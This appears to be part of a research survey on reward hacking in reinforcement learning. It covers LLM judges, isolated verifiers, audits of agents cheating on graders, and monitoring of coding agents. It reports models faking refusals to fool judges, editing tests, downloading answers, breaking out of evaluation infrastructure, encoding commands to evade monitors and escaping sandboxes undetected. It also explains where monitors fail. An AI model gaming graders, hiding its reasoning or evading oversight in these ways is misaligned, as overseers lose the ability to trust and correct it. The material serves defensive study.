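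A model's claims about its own work are harder to withhold from a judge in written tasks than in agent tasks. A judge of the invoicing program can ignore the agent's report and test the program by creating an invoice, but in an essay or a derivation, the claims and the work are part of the same text. Requiring the judge to quote that text adds no outside information, but it makes the judge look for the work and give less weight to the claims.

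The regrading was done after training, so it does not show how well the stricter instructions would work as a reward. A policy trained on them might learn to write easily quoted sentences that still do not answer the question. The original score had also become less useful for training. In 41.2% of groups, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric provided no training signal in those groups.

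In a second run, the larger model's prompt no longer included the instruction to maximize the score, but this did not solve the problem. The small model learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting such lists flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

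The model prepared the other way made far fewer claims that its answers were correct. During that preparation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, which could see the rubric, gave to each possible next word. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of the small model's answers. The researchers suggest that imitating complete answers may have taught the first model to make such claims, which the judge then rewarded.

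Regrading lowered the second model's average only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it covered too few answers to lower the average by much. The two preparations' scores were closer when a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied similar rules to every answer on held-out science questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the second preparation scored 0.735 and the first 0.682. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815.

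### Judges that reason before scoring

If better instructions help a judge notice missing work, more reasoning might help too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used scores from a larger "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before scoring and some of which scored immediately. They then used the smaller judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

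Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason ended up hacking it. The training score approached its maximum while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but a judge with 14 billion parameters, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and rubrics written by the gold judge all failed to prevent it. The rubrics did raise the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 88 to 90 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform in training.

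With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model, asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, had refused and claimed that a platform policy banned such writing. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected.

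The gold judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation. The researchers rewrote them several times to target this trick, but it still worked. It also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this small Llama-3.1-8B policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained without the written reasoning led to ordinary hacking, in which the gold score fell. Imitating the reasoning may have also passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that fooled the smaller reasoning judge fooled the gold judge too. Longer reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated higher, but the judge was still reading text that the policy had written.

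### A second judge outside training

A developer can keep a separate judge out of training and use it to check whether the training score still reflects quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used three such judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three held-out judges rejected.

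| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the two judges made similar kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited content the answer never stated, or accepted on-topic statements that did not make the required point. On HealthBench, the policy trained on medical questions with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of the run.

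However, a held-out judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. When the three held-out judges used the rubric on medical questions, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers had more chances to earn points even when they contained more errors.

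The researchers also found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to those answers when it could not see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the held-out judges' scores peaked. With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising past that point.

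A held-out judge is harder to exploit because the policy has not trained against it. But it evaluates the same answer without any new evidence, and Liu and colleagues' results show how its evaluation can fail when judges share a weakness. A developer who used the held-out judge's score to choose among many training runs would also gradually select for its mistakes.

### Dropping criteria at random

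A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step, such as a bulleted summary that satisfies "well organized." *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each step, so the shortcut earns credit only when its criterion remains. All answers to one prompt in a given step are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

GPT-4o-mini served as the training judge, and a more expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as a gold judge whose scores did not affect the reward. In every run on science questions with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked near step 200 and then fell.

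| Share of criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Fall by step 600 | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 points | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 points | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 points | 57.4 |

On medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average over the same steps from 28.2 to 30.1, but dropping 60% lowered it to 27.7. In runs extended to two passes through the training data, 50% dropout kept its advantage over no dropout on both subjects, but it only slowed the decline. At step 600 on science questions, criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected made up 34.7% of all criteria with 50% dropout, compared with 43.4% without dropout.

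Some of the weakness comes from criteria that repeat one another. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the shortcut usually still raises the score. Removing similar criteria together increases that chance to 50%. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the average gold score, depending on the model and subject. Most configurations had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

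Dropout makes any one shortcut a less reliable way to earn reward, but it adds no information about the answer. A trick that satisfies most criteria at once, such as a believable claim to have met the whole rubric, could still work.

### Operating the finished page

An evaluator can bring outside information into the reward by testing the result. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) used this approach for web pages written by a coding model. By contrast, a static judge, which read the page's source code and looked at screenshots, ranked eight models in much the same order as people did but agreed with only 34% to 41% of people's individual comparisons. When static judges supplied the reward, models learned to write longer and longer styling and program code, which raised their scores.

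The team's interactive judge works in three stages. One model reads the task and a description of the page, then plans actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out those actions in a live browser and records what happens. Finally, a judge model scores the recorded behaviour against a rubric. If the page has a button for saving an invoice, the judge can see what happens after a click, whereas a screenshot shows only the button.

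The interactive judge led to higher test scores than the static judges, and code length stayed stable. In a separate experiment, the team generated four pages for each task, kept the one the interactive judge scored highest, and trained a model on those pages. The model's score on an internal evaluation with human graders rose from 78 to 84. Choosing the best of four puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does, so this result shows that the judge can pick better pages, but not how long a model could train against it before learning to exploit it.

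The browser session is outside information because the policy does not choose the actions or write the record of what happened. But the judge also receives the source code, and the planner works from a description that the policy's page supplies. A page could display "Invoice saved" without saving anything, and the judge would detect this only if the planned actions included reopening the invoice. The planner chooses all the actions in advance, so it cannot follow up on anything suspicious.

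Reference answers have a similar limit when a judge model does part of the comparison. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for assistants that send messages, edit calendars and use other phone apps. It compares the assistant's actions with a list that human annotators prepared. On 450 labelled episodes, 99% of those it passed were real successes, compared with 53% for a judge model alone. Names and identifiers must match exactly, but a judge model decides whether free text, such as the body of an email, is acceptable. During reinforcement learning, an agent began filling those text fields with increasingly complex, code-like strings, and the judge accepted actions it should have rejected. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this.

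The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward will stay effective as models improve, and that developers will have to keep updating their evaluators. The long runs with reasoning judges and with rubric dropout support that view, since the policies in both eventually scored well without doing better work. Code length stayed stable under the interactive judge, which shows that one known exploit did not return, but a policy could still learn to build pages that work only for the actions the planner usually chooses.

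## Audits of agent runs and of the programs that grade them

Confident wording doesn't change the results of a test suite. But a coding agent often works on the same computer as the tests that will grade it, so it may be able to edit them, find the expected answers or write its own score. A separated verifier removes many of these opportunities by grading the work somewhere the agent never had access to.

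### Grading the work somewhere else

Two papers from late 2026 describe the design in detail. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present 69 software projects in which an agent keeps extending its own code over 5 to 15 steps, with a separate verifier for each step. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, convert existing tasks to a similar design automatically and then look for ways to cheat it. A full version works like this:

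1. The agent works in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. It has the instructions and often some practice tests, but not the tests that count. In 56 of the 69 Multi-step SWE projects, it has no network access except to the language model that runs it.
2. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the infrastructure copies its declared outputs into a second container. A list called the output specification names the files that may cross.
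3. The verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any ready-built program the agent left behind.
4. It runs the rebuilt program on hidden cases, under a user account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the reward.
5. It ends any processes that the agent's code started, and only then computes the reward. If the build fails, too few tests run or time runs out, the reward is zero.

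In the invoicing example, the agent would hand over the source code of the date module. Commenting out the February check in its own copy of the tests would achieve nothing, because the verifier has another copy.

The last two steps matter because the verifier has to run code that the agent wrote. The Multi-step SWE team attacked early versions of its own verifiers and found several exploits. In one attack, a background process overwrote the reward file with full marks. In another, the submission included its own test runner, which reported every test as passed. A third attack read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. In a speed test, a program that stored its answers to repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The team added a check after each successful attack. The speed test, for example,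 now changes the input on every timed call.

Hidden cases also catch ordinary mistakes. One agent's page-layout program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such layouts, compared with 22 hidden ones. The agents' own reports were little help in identifying failures. The verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any problems, compared with 65% of all steps.

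It is hard to decide which files should be allowed to cross into the grading environment. To draft a list, Zeng and colleagues run a task's reference solution in a disposable container and see which files it changes. This first list is deliberately broad and typically includes the whole working directory. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, that let the agent's version of the tests replace the real ones. But if the list is too short, honest solutions can fail. In an image-classification task, all 11 known solutions passed with a shorter list, and then a newly written honest solution failed because it needed a file that the list left out.

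### How often agents touch the grading path

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains coding agents on software repairs. While building it, the team measured how often several kinds of interference occurred before they added defences.

| What happened | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the project's change history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works and restore it for grading |
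| The agent edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| The agent downloaded the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access with a firewall the agent cannot change |
| The grader applied the reference fix itself | 2.5% of inspected tasks | Remove the faulty tasks |

A project's history can contain the fix the agent is supposed to write, but these rates don't measure how often an action raised the reward. Some of the actions may have been innocent, since programmers read old changes to understand a project and often update tests when they fix a bug. The faulty graders are a different problem, because a grader that installs the correct fix before running the tests can pass a submission that does nothing.

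*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen team, compares such actions with success rates. After the team had removed later changes from project histories and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it, its model Qwen-Turbo passed the tests in 60.0% of training episodes.

| What the model did | Share of episodes | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
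| Tampered with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitted its code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looked up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

After the team took precautions, episodes with tampering succeeded less often than average, while episodes in which the model found the solution succeeded more often. The model may have tampered mostly on tasks it could not solve, so the lower success rate doesn't prove that tampering was useless.

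Models also cheat in tests that are not part of training. In the cyber tests run by AISI, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

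AISI used a language model to read the trajectories and count these attempts. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the model misses some cases. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. They know of no cheats that went uncaught in those results, but they may have missed some.

Shortcuts can noticeably distort published scores. NIST cites a finding by the company Scale AI that models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Shortcuts also make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended.

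Zeng and colleagues describe an audit that measured how many tasks agents could cheat on, not how often they try. Three models, told to find shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, succeeded on 409 of them, or 22%. On the widely used benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

### How much separation helps

Zeng and colleagues measured what separation achieves on its own and what further repairs add. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair 102 command-line tasks, then instructed stronger models to attack them by earning the reward without doing the task. The table gives results for the strongest attacker, Claude Opus 5.

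| What the model had | Original task | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack instructions only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Instructions to solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The first three rows show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the share of honest attempts that passed. Separation was very effective against known exploits, most of which replaced programs on the computer where the tests ran. It made almost no difference when the attacker could read the verifier's code and look for mistakes in the checks.

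The repairs came from a loop between two copies of the weaker model. One, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward dishonestly. The other, the fixer, studies each successful attack and changes the agent's environment, the verifier or the output specification. Each repair must pass a review, and the repaired task must accept known honest solutions. Another copy of the model must then solve the repaired task from scratch without seeing the verifier. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the loop continues for up to 15 rounds.

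A task to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor shows why one round of attack and repair is rarely enough. In one attack, the hacker's program returned correct results while the verifier checked them and zeros while it measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results too. The timed runs all had the same input, so the hacker then calculated the answer once and reused it. The fixer then gave every run a new input.

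Each part of the method contributed. When Opus could read the verifier's code, 63.1% of its attacks still succeeded after the full method was applied. That rate was 91.2% when the weaker hacker could not read the code during the repairs, and 86.6% when the fixer could not change the output specification. Skipping all the checks on repairs made the verifier slightly harder to hack, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. The full method cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some review calls.

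Even after the repairs, Opus succeeded at least once in three tries on 71.6% of the tasks when it could read the verifier's code. This is a severe test, because most agents can't read that code. However, a policy in training can learn a lot about a hidden verifier from thousands of rewards. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired tasks, so they don't know how well the repairs would hold up there.

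### Two cheats that a separate verifier accepted

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in recorded runs. They started from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks and labelled 456 trajectories, each reviewed by three people. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking.

The 69% rate applies only to the labelled trajectories, which included some exploits that people deliberately elicited. The 314 cases are about 1% of the 31,000 runs, and the study did not label the rest, so the overall rate could be anywhere above about 1%.

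The first hacking attempt came at a median of 60% of the way through a run, and the first success at 76%. Inspecting the agent's environment at the start would therefore miss most of the hacking. Checking the final answer can miss it too, since two of the cases passed a verifier that ran in a separate environment.

In the first case, an agent had to prove a mathematical theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent submitted source code containing a setting that turned off part of this checking, followed by an invalid proof. The verifier correctly rebuilt the project from scratch, but it awarded full marks. The agent had not altered the verifier, but because of the setting in its submission, passing the check no longer showed that the proof was valid.

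Banning that setting would stop only this version of the cheat. Zheng and colleagues argue that designers should instead decide which parts of a submission are allowed to affect how the grader works. The problem also extends beyond configuration files. In another run, an agent had to write a program that planned a robot's movements. When the verifier ran it, the program changed the verifier's model of the robot so that the parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass the physical checks.

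In the second case, the submitted answer was correct. The agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. All ten tests passed. Another agent solved the same task honestly from the records and received the same reward. Testing the finished file could not distinguish the two runs, because they differed in how the agents had obtained the answer. Blocking access to the repository would have prevented the cheat. To detect it afterwards, an evaluator would need a record of what the agent downloaded and a person or model to recognize the files as answers.

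Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of the hacking each of several protections would have prevented. They took the known exploits and asked whether a given protection would have made each one impossible. Running the verifier in a separate environment closed the known routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four kinds of failure:

- the agent sees hidden information
- it changes something the grader controls
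- undeclared material reaches the grader
- the score comes from a source the agent can influence

Neither separation nor any of the other protections, such as read-only files or a block on network access, helped with graders that treat a crash or a missing result as a pass, or with tests that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. The estimates also assume that an agent whose route was blocked would not have found another. There is reason to doubt this, because the hacker in the repair loop kept finding new attacks.

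### Infrastructure records and transcripts

A task with a weakness can still produce an honest run, as the billing example shows. To tell whether a run was honest, BenchShield uses the software that runs the evaluation to record which protected files the agent saw or changed, what it submitted, what the grader read and where the reward came from. Language models then review questions that the records alone cannot settle, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers.

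A transcript often doesn't show whether an action affected the score. In the Lean run, for example, the agent also tried to alter a stored copy of earlier build results, then gave up. Someone reading the transcript would see two suspicious edits and would need the infrastructure records to learn that only one of them reached the grader.

The researchers tested BenchShield on 144 runs:

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
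|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no weakness exposed | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, in a task with a weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield's published accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict, and it falls to 84% if missing verdicts count as errors. The test was also fairly controlled, since the 34 runs in the first row used the tasks' own reference solutions and the exploits were replays of known cases. BenchShield never certified an exploit as a clean run, but it mistook two exploits for honest runs in tasks with a weakness.

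In a separate test, a language model had to detect hacking from the task, the transcript and the outcome alone. It was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the others. Tossing a coin would have produced fewer errors of both kinds, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't fully explain the result. The model may have defined hacking differently, since BenchShield counts failed attempts as violations. It also had to give a verdict every time and judged a different set of runs. The gap between 36% and 96% is therefore only a rough measure of the value of infrastructure records.

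The basic structural check needs no language model and takes less than two minutes. The full review costs $5 to $10 per run, which may be reasonable for an important benchmark result, but a training run can involve many thousands of episodes.

Recording the agent's actions can also miss some tampering. The program that changed the robot's weight did so only when the verifier ran it, after the agent had finished. BenchShield detected this because one of its reviewing models read the submitted code and the edits that produced it.

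### Penalizing shortcuts during training

The Qwen team used records of this kind to change the reward. Its training tasks come from real software repairs. The agent receives the broken project and a description of the problem, and the reward depends on tests that accompanied the original repair.

These tests can be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. Some task descriptions referred to private discussions that the agent could not read, and some tests required details missing from the description, including a spelling mistake in the expected output. The team therefore built an agentic task-quality judge that explores the project and assesses whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On human-labelled tasks, its best version had an F1 score of about 81 for assessing whether the tests matched, and most versions scored above 90 for assessing whether the instructions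 were clear.

Filtering out poor tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, which led the team to attribute some failures to bad tests rather than hard problems.

The second measure was a behaviour monitor that checked each episode's commands, network requests, file edits and use of the project's history for signs of a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. The agent received a penalty if the monitor found one. After each stretch of training, another agent inspected a sample of recent episodes, focusing on those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then added any new shortcuts that kept recurring to the monitor's list.

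The team credits the two measures together, but the published comparison is between training with and without the monitor. These are the averages over three software-repair benchmarks:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

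With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without it. Yet more than two fifths of that model's successes involved a flagged shortcut. Late in its training, its clean success rate dropped sharply while its test results could still look good.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which successes counted as clean. A model can learn to evade such a monitor, as an agent did in the REALab experiments. Updating the list of shortcuts makes this harder but does not rule it out, particularly if the reviewing agent has the same blind spots. A check by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would be stronger evidence.

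Even so, the monitor had an advantage over a judge that reads the model's account of its work, because it used the network log, which a better explanation could not change. To avoid a penalty for downloading the reference repair, the model had to stop downloading it or find a way to do so that the monitor missed.

### Signed reward records

A log is useful as outside information only if the agent can't alter it. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) protects the log with digital signatures, which make any later change detectable. Software outside the agent's reach signs each command and network request before it takes effect, and also signs any attempt to open a forbidden file. When the run ends, the software signs the final state of the services the agent used. A verifier without network access then calculates the reward from this signed record, and anyone with a copy can repeat the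 calculation.

One task asked agents to replace a leaked credential without opening a file that held other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 episodes, the agent opened the file, usually while searching the whole project for remaining copies of the leaked credential. Some agents kept the file's contents out of their search results, but the search had still opened the file. A grader that checked only the finished system would have missed these violations. In another 24 episodes, the instructions repeated the rule and explained that searching a file counted as opening it, and no agent broke the rule.

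Ghosh also tests each grader before release. Honest solutions must receive full marks, and scripted cheats, 40 in all across the released tasks, must receive none. One script wrote a secret key backwards into a file and received full marks because the grader did not recognize the key. Signatures could not prevent this, since the record was accurate, so Ghosh added a check for disguised copies. No model has yet trained against these graders, and Ghosh warns that one that did might find gaps that the scripts and ordinary episodes did not reveal.

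## What monitors of working agents read

When an agent does real work inside a company, there is usually no reference solution to compare its work with, and nobody can restore the company's systems from a clean copy after every task. Developers therefore also use monitors to look for misconduct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Some of the most useful evidence is text that the agent wrote.

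### Reasoning, actions and outside records

Suppose the invoicing program's coding agent needs a customer's invoice on a test machine that it can't copy files to directly. Although the owner has forbidden it to send customer data outside, the agent uploads the invoice to a public file-sharing site and downloads it from there. A monitor could learn about this from three sources.

| What the monitor reads | What it reveals | How the agent could shape it |
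|---|---|---|
| The agent's chain of thought | Why it uploaded the file, and whether it had noticed the rule | By leaving out the plan, describing it misleadingly or never writing it down |
| Its actions and tool results | The upload command and the site's reply | By choosing a command whose purpose is hard to recognize |
| Records it cannot write to, such as a firewall log | A connection to the site, with its time and size | Only through what it does, for example by using a connection that the log doesn't cover |

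An agent has much more freedom over its reasoning than over its actions. It can write any reasoning it likes, or none, but it can't upload a file without running something that uploads it. Some tool results are easier for the agent to fake than others. An outside website's reply is hard to fake, but a script the agent wrote can print anything the agent chooses.

However, it is often hard to tell an agent's motive from its actions. Ghosh's agents usually opened the forbidden file of secrets during an ordinary search of the project, and an agent that was after the secrets might have run the same search. Infrastructure records are the hardest of the three to distort, but they contain even less evidence of motive. For example, the model that tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure set off a security alert, which works whatever the model writes about its intentions. Investigators still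 need other evidence to find out what led to the attempt.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews. It adds two places to look: a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing text, and the messages that agents send one another.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local set-ups.

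OpenAI's monitor read episodes after the agent had acted, and the company sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand.

Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these alerts. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the moderate alerts came from employees who were provoking misconduct to test the system, so the alert rate doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

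The real misconduct included agents encoding commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some agents also wrote text intended to make a user follow hidden instructions. In one case, after an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with demands, such as to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Overall, it concluded that the agents were too eager to work around restrictions while pursuing the user's goal. It found no evidence of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

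The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but a kind of misconduct that both employees and the monitor miss would not appear in either count.

Using OpenAI's latest model as the monitor also means it may be reading the work of another copy of itself. The judges that favoured their own model's output give some reason to worry about this, and a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI's monitoring team accepted the concern but thought its most capable models were still the best choice for most monitoring. The team also had other models, including older ones, read the same trajectories.

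*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published by the evaluation group METR, identified several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood that July.

A week after that review, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activations for warning signs. A model-based reviewer comes next, then an investigative agent, then a further automated investigation, and finally people who can intervene. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. The audits are useful because recorded incidents include only misconduct that somebody has already found.

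OpenAI has also begun to publish some of what it finds. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. In at least one case the company slowed its own work. According to an OpenAI employee quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, it took down a popular internal system for further testing.

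### Why a monitor reads what the agent wrote

A monitor can still learn from an agent's reasoning, even though rewritten reasoning swayed judges in controlled tests. Those judges believed claims that made the agent look good, whereas a monitor mostly looks for statements that make the agent look bad. If the coding agent writes that it will comment out the February check because it can't fix the date, the monitor has good reason to take that seriously, since an agent that hadn't planned this would gain nothing by writing it. The monitor has no such reason to trust a statement that the upload was authorized, and should check it against other evidence.

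According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning selects for reasoning that helps the model reach a highly rewarded answer and does not penalize what the model writes along the way. The chain of thought then works as a private workspace, so it tends to contain the steps the model actually uses, including those that would look bad to a user.

OpenAI tested how well this works with 13 evaluations, which covered 24 environments. They are of three types:

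- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that the researchers can check reliably, such as reward hacking on a programming task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

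The score, called g-mean², is the share of relevant episodes that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other episodes that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the episodes with reward hacking and doesn't flag 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a monitor that flags every episode scores zero.

Intervention evaluations need to adjust for how often a model gives the hinted answer without using the hint. If a model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it, the hint accounts for 60 of those 80 points, or three quarters of the hinted answers. A monitor therefore shouldn't be expected to find evidence of the hint's influence in all of them.

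In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. More time to reason also helped monitors more when they could read the agent's reasoning. The main weakness was very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether sycophantic reasoning is visible. For comparison, OpenAI also tested three models from other developers that make their full reasoning available, and concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable.

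Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose between running a large model with little reasoning and a smaller one with more. OpenAI found that the smaller model could reach similar capability and be easier to monitor, but needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It compared models across a hundredfold range of pre-training computation, but trained each one only once, and one was a clear outlier.

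In another experiment, the researchers asked the model a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used a hint. The monitor improved more when it could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up than when it saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to users but revealed more in their reasoning.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that a model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in that step. Monitoring fails when the monitor can't fill in a missing step or can't understand a written one.

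Some experts think monitoring actions may be enough to prevent harm, since an agent has to act to do damage and developers can block or undo suspicious actions, but experts AISI interviewed disagreed about this. In later tests, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor saw only the models' actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

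That figure leaves out the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The figures still suggest that action monitors are becoming less effective, but they don't show how many of the escapes a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have caught.

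Many companies that use agents cannot choose freely between the two kinds of monitor. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning but withholds the original text. Some of Anthropic's models leave the reasoning out by default. The invoicing program's owner would have to rely on a summary, the agent's actions and her server's logs, whereas OpenAI can read everything its own agents write.

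### When models reason without writing

A monitor can read only the reasoning that a model writes down. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text. As models improve, they need to write out these steps for fewer tasks.

AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that, by AISI's estimate, would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. 凤凰网 reports that the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Planning to edit a test file is presumably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model with this ability might not need to write such a plan down. The result doesn't show that models conceal plans this way, and success at mathematics may not carry over to a long task with many tool calls.

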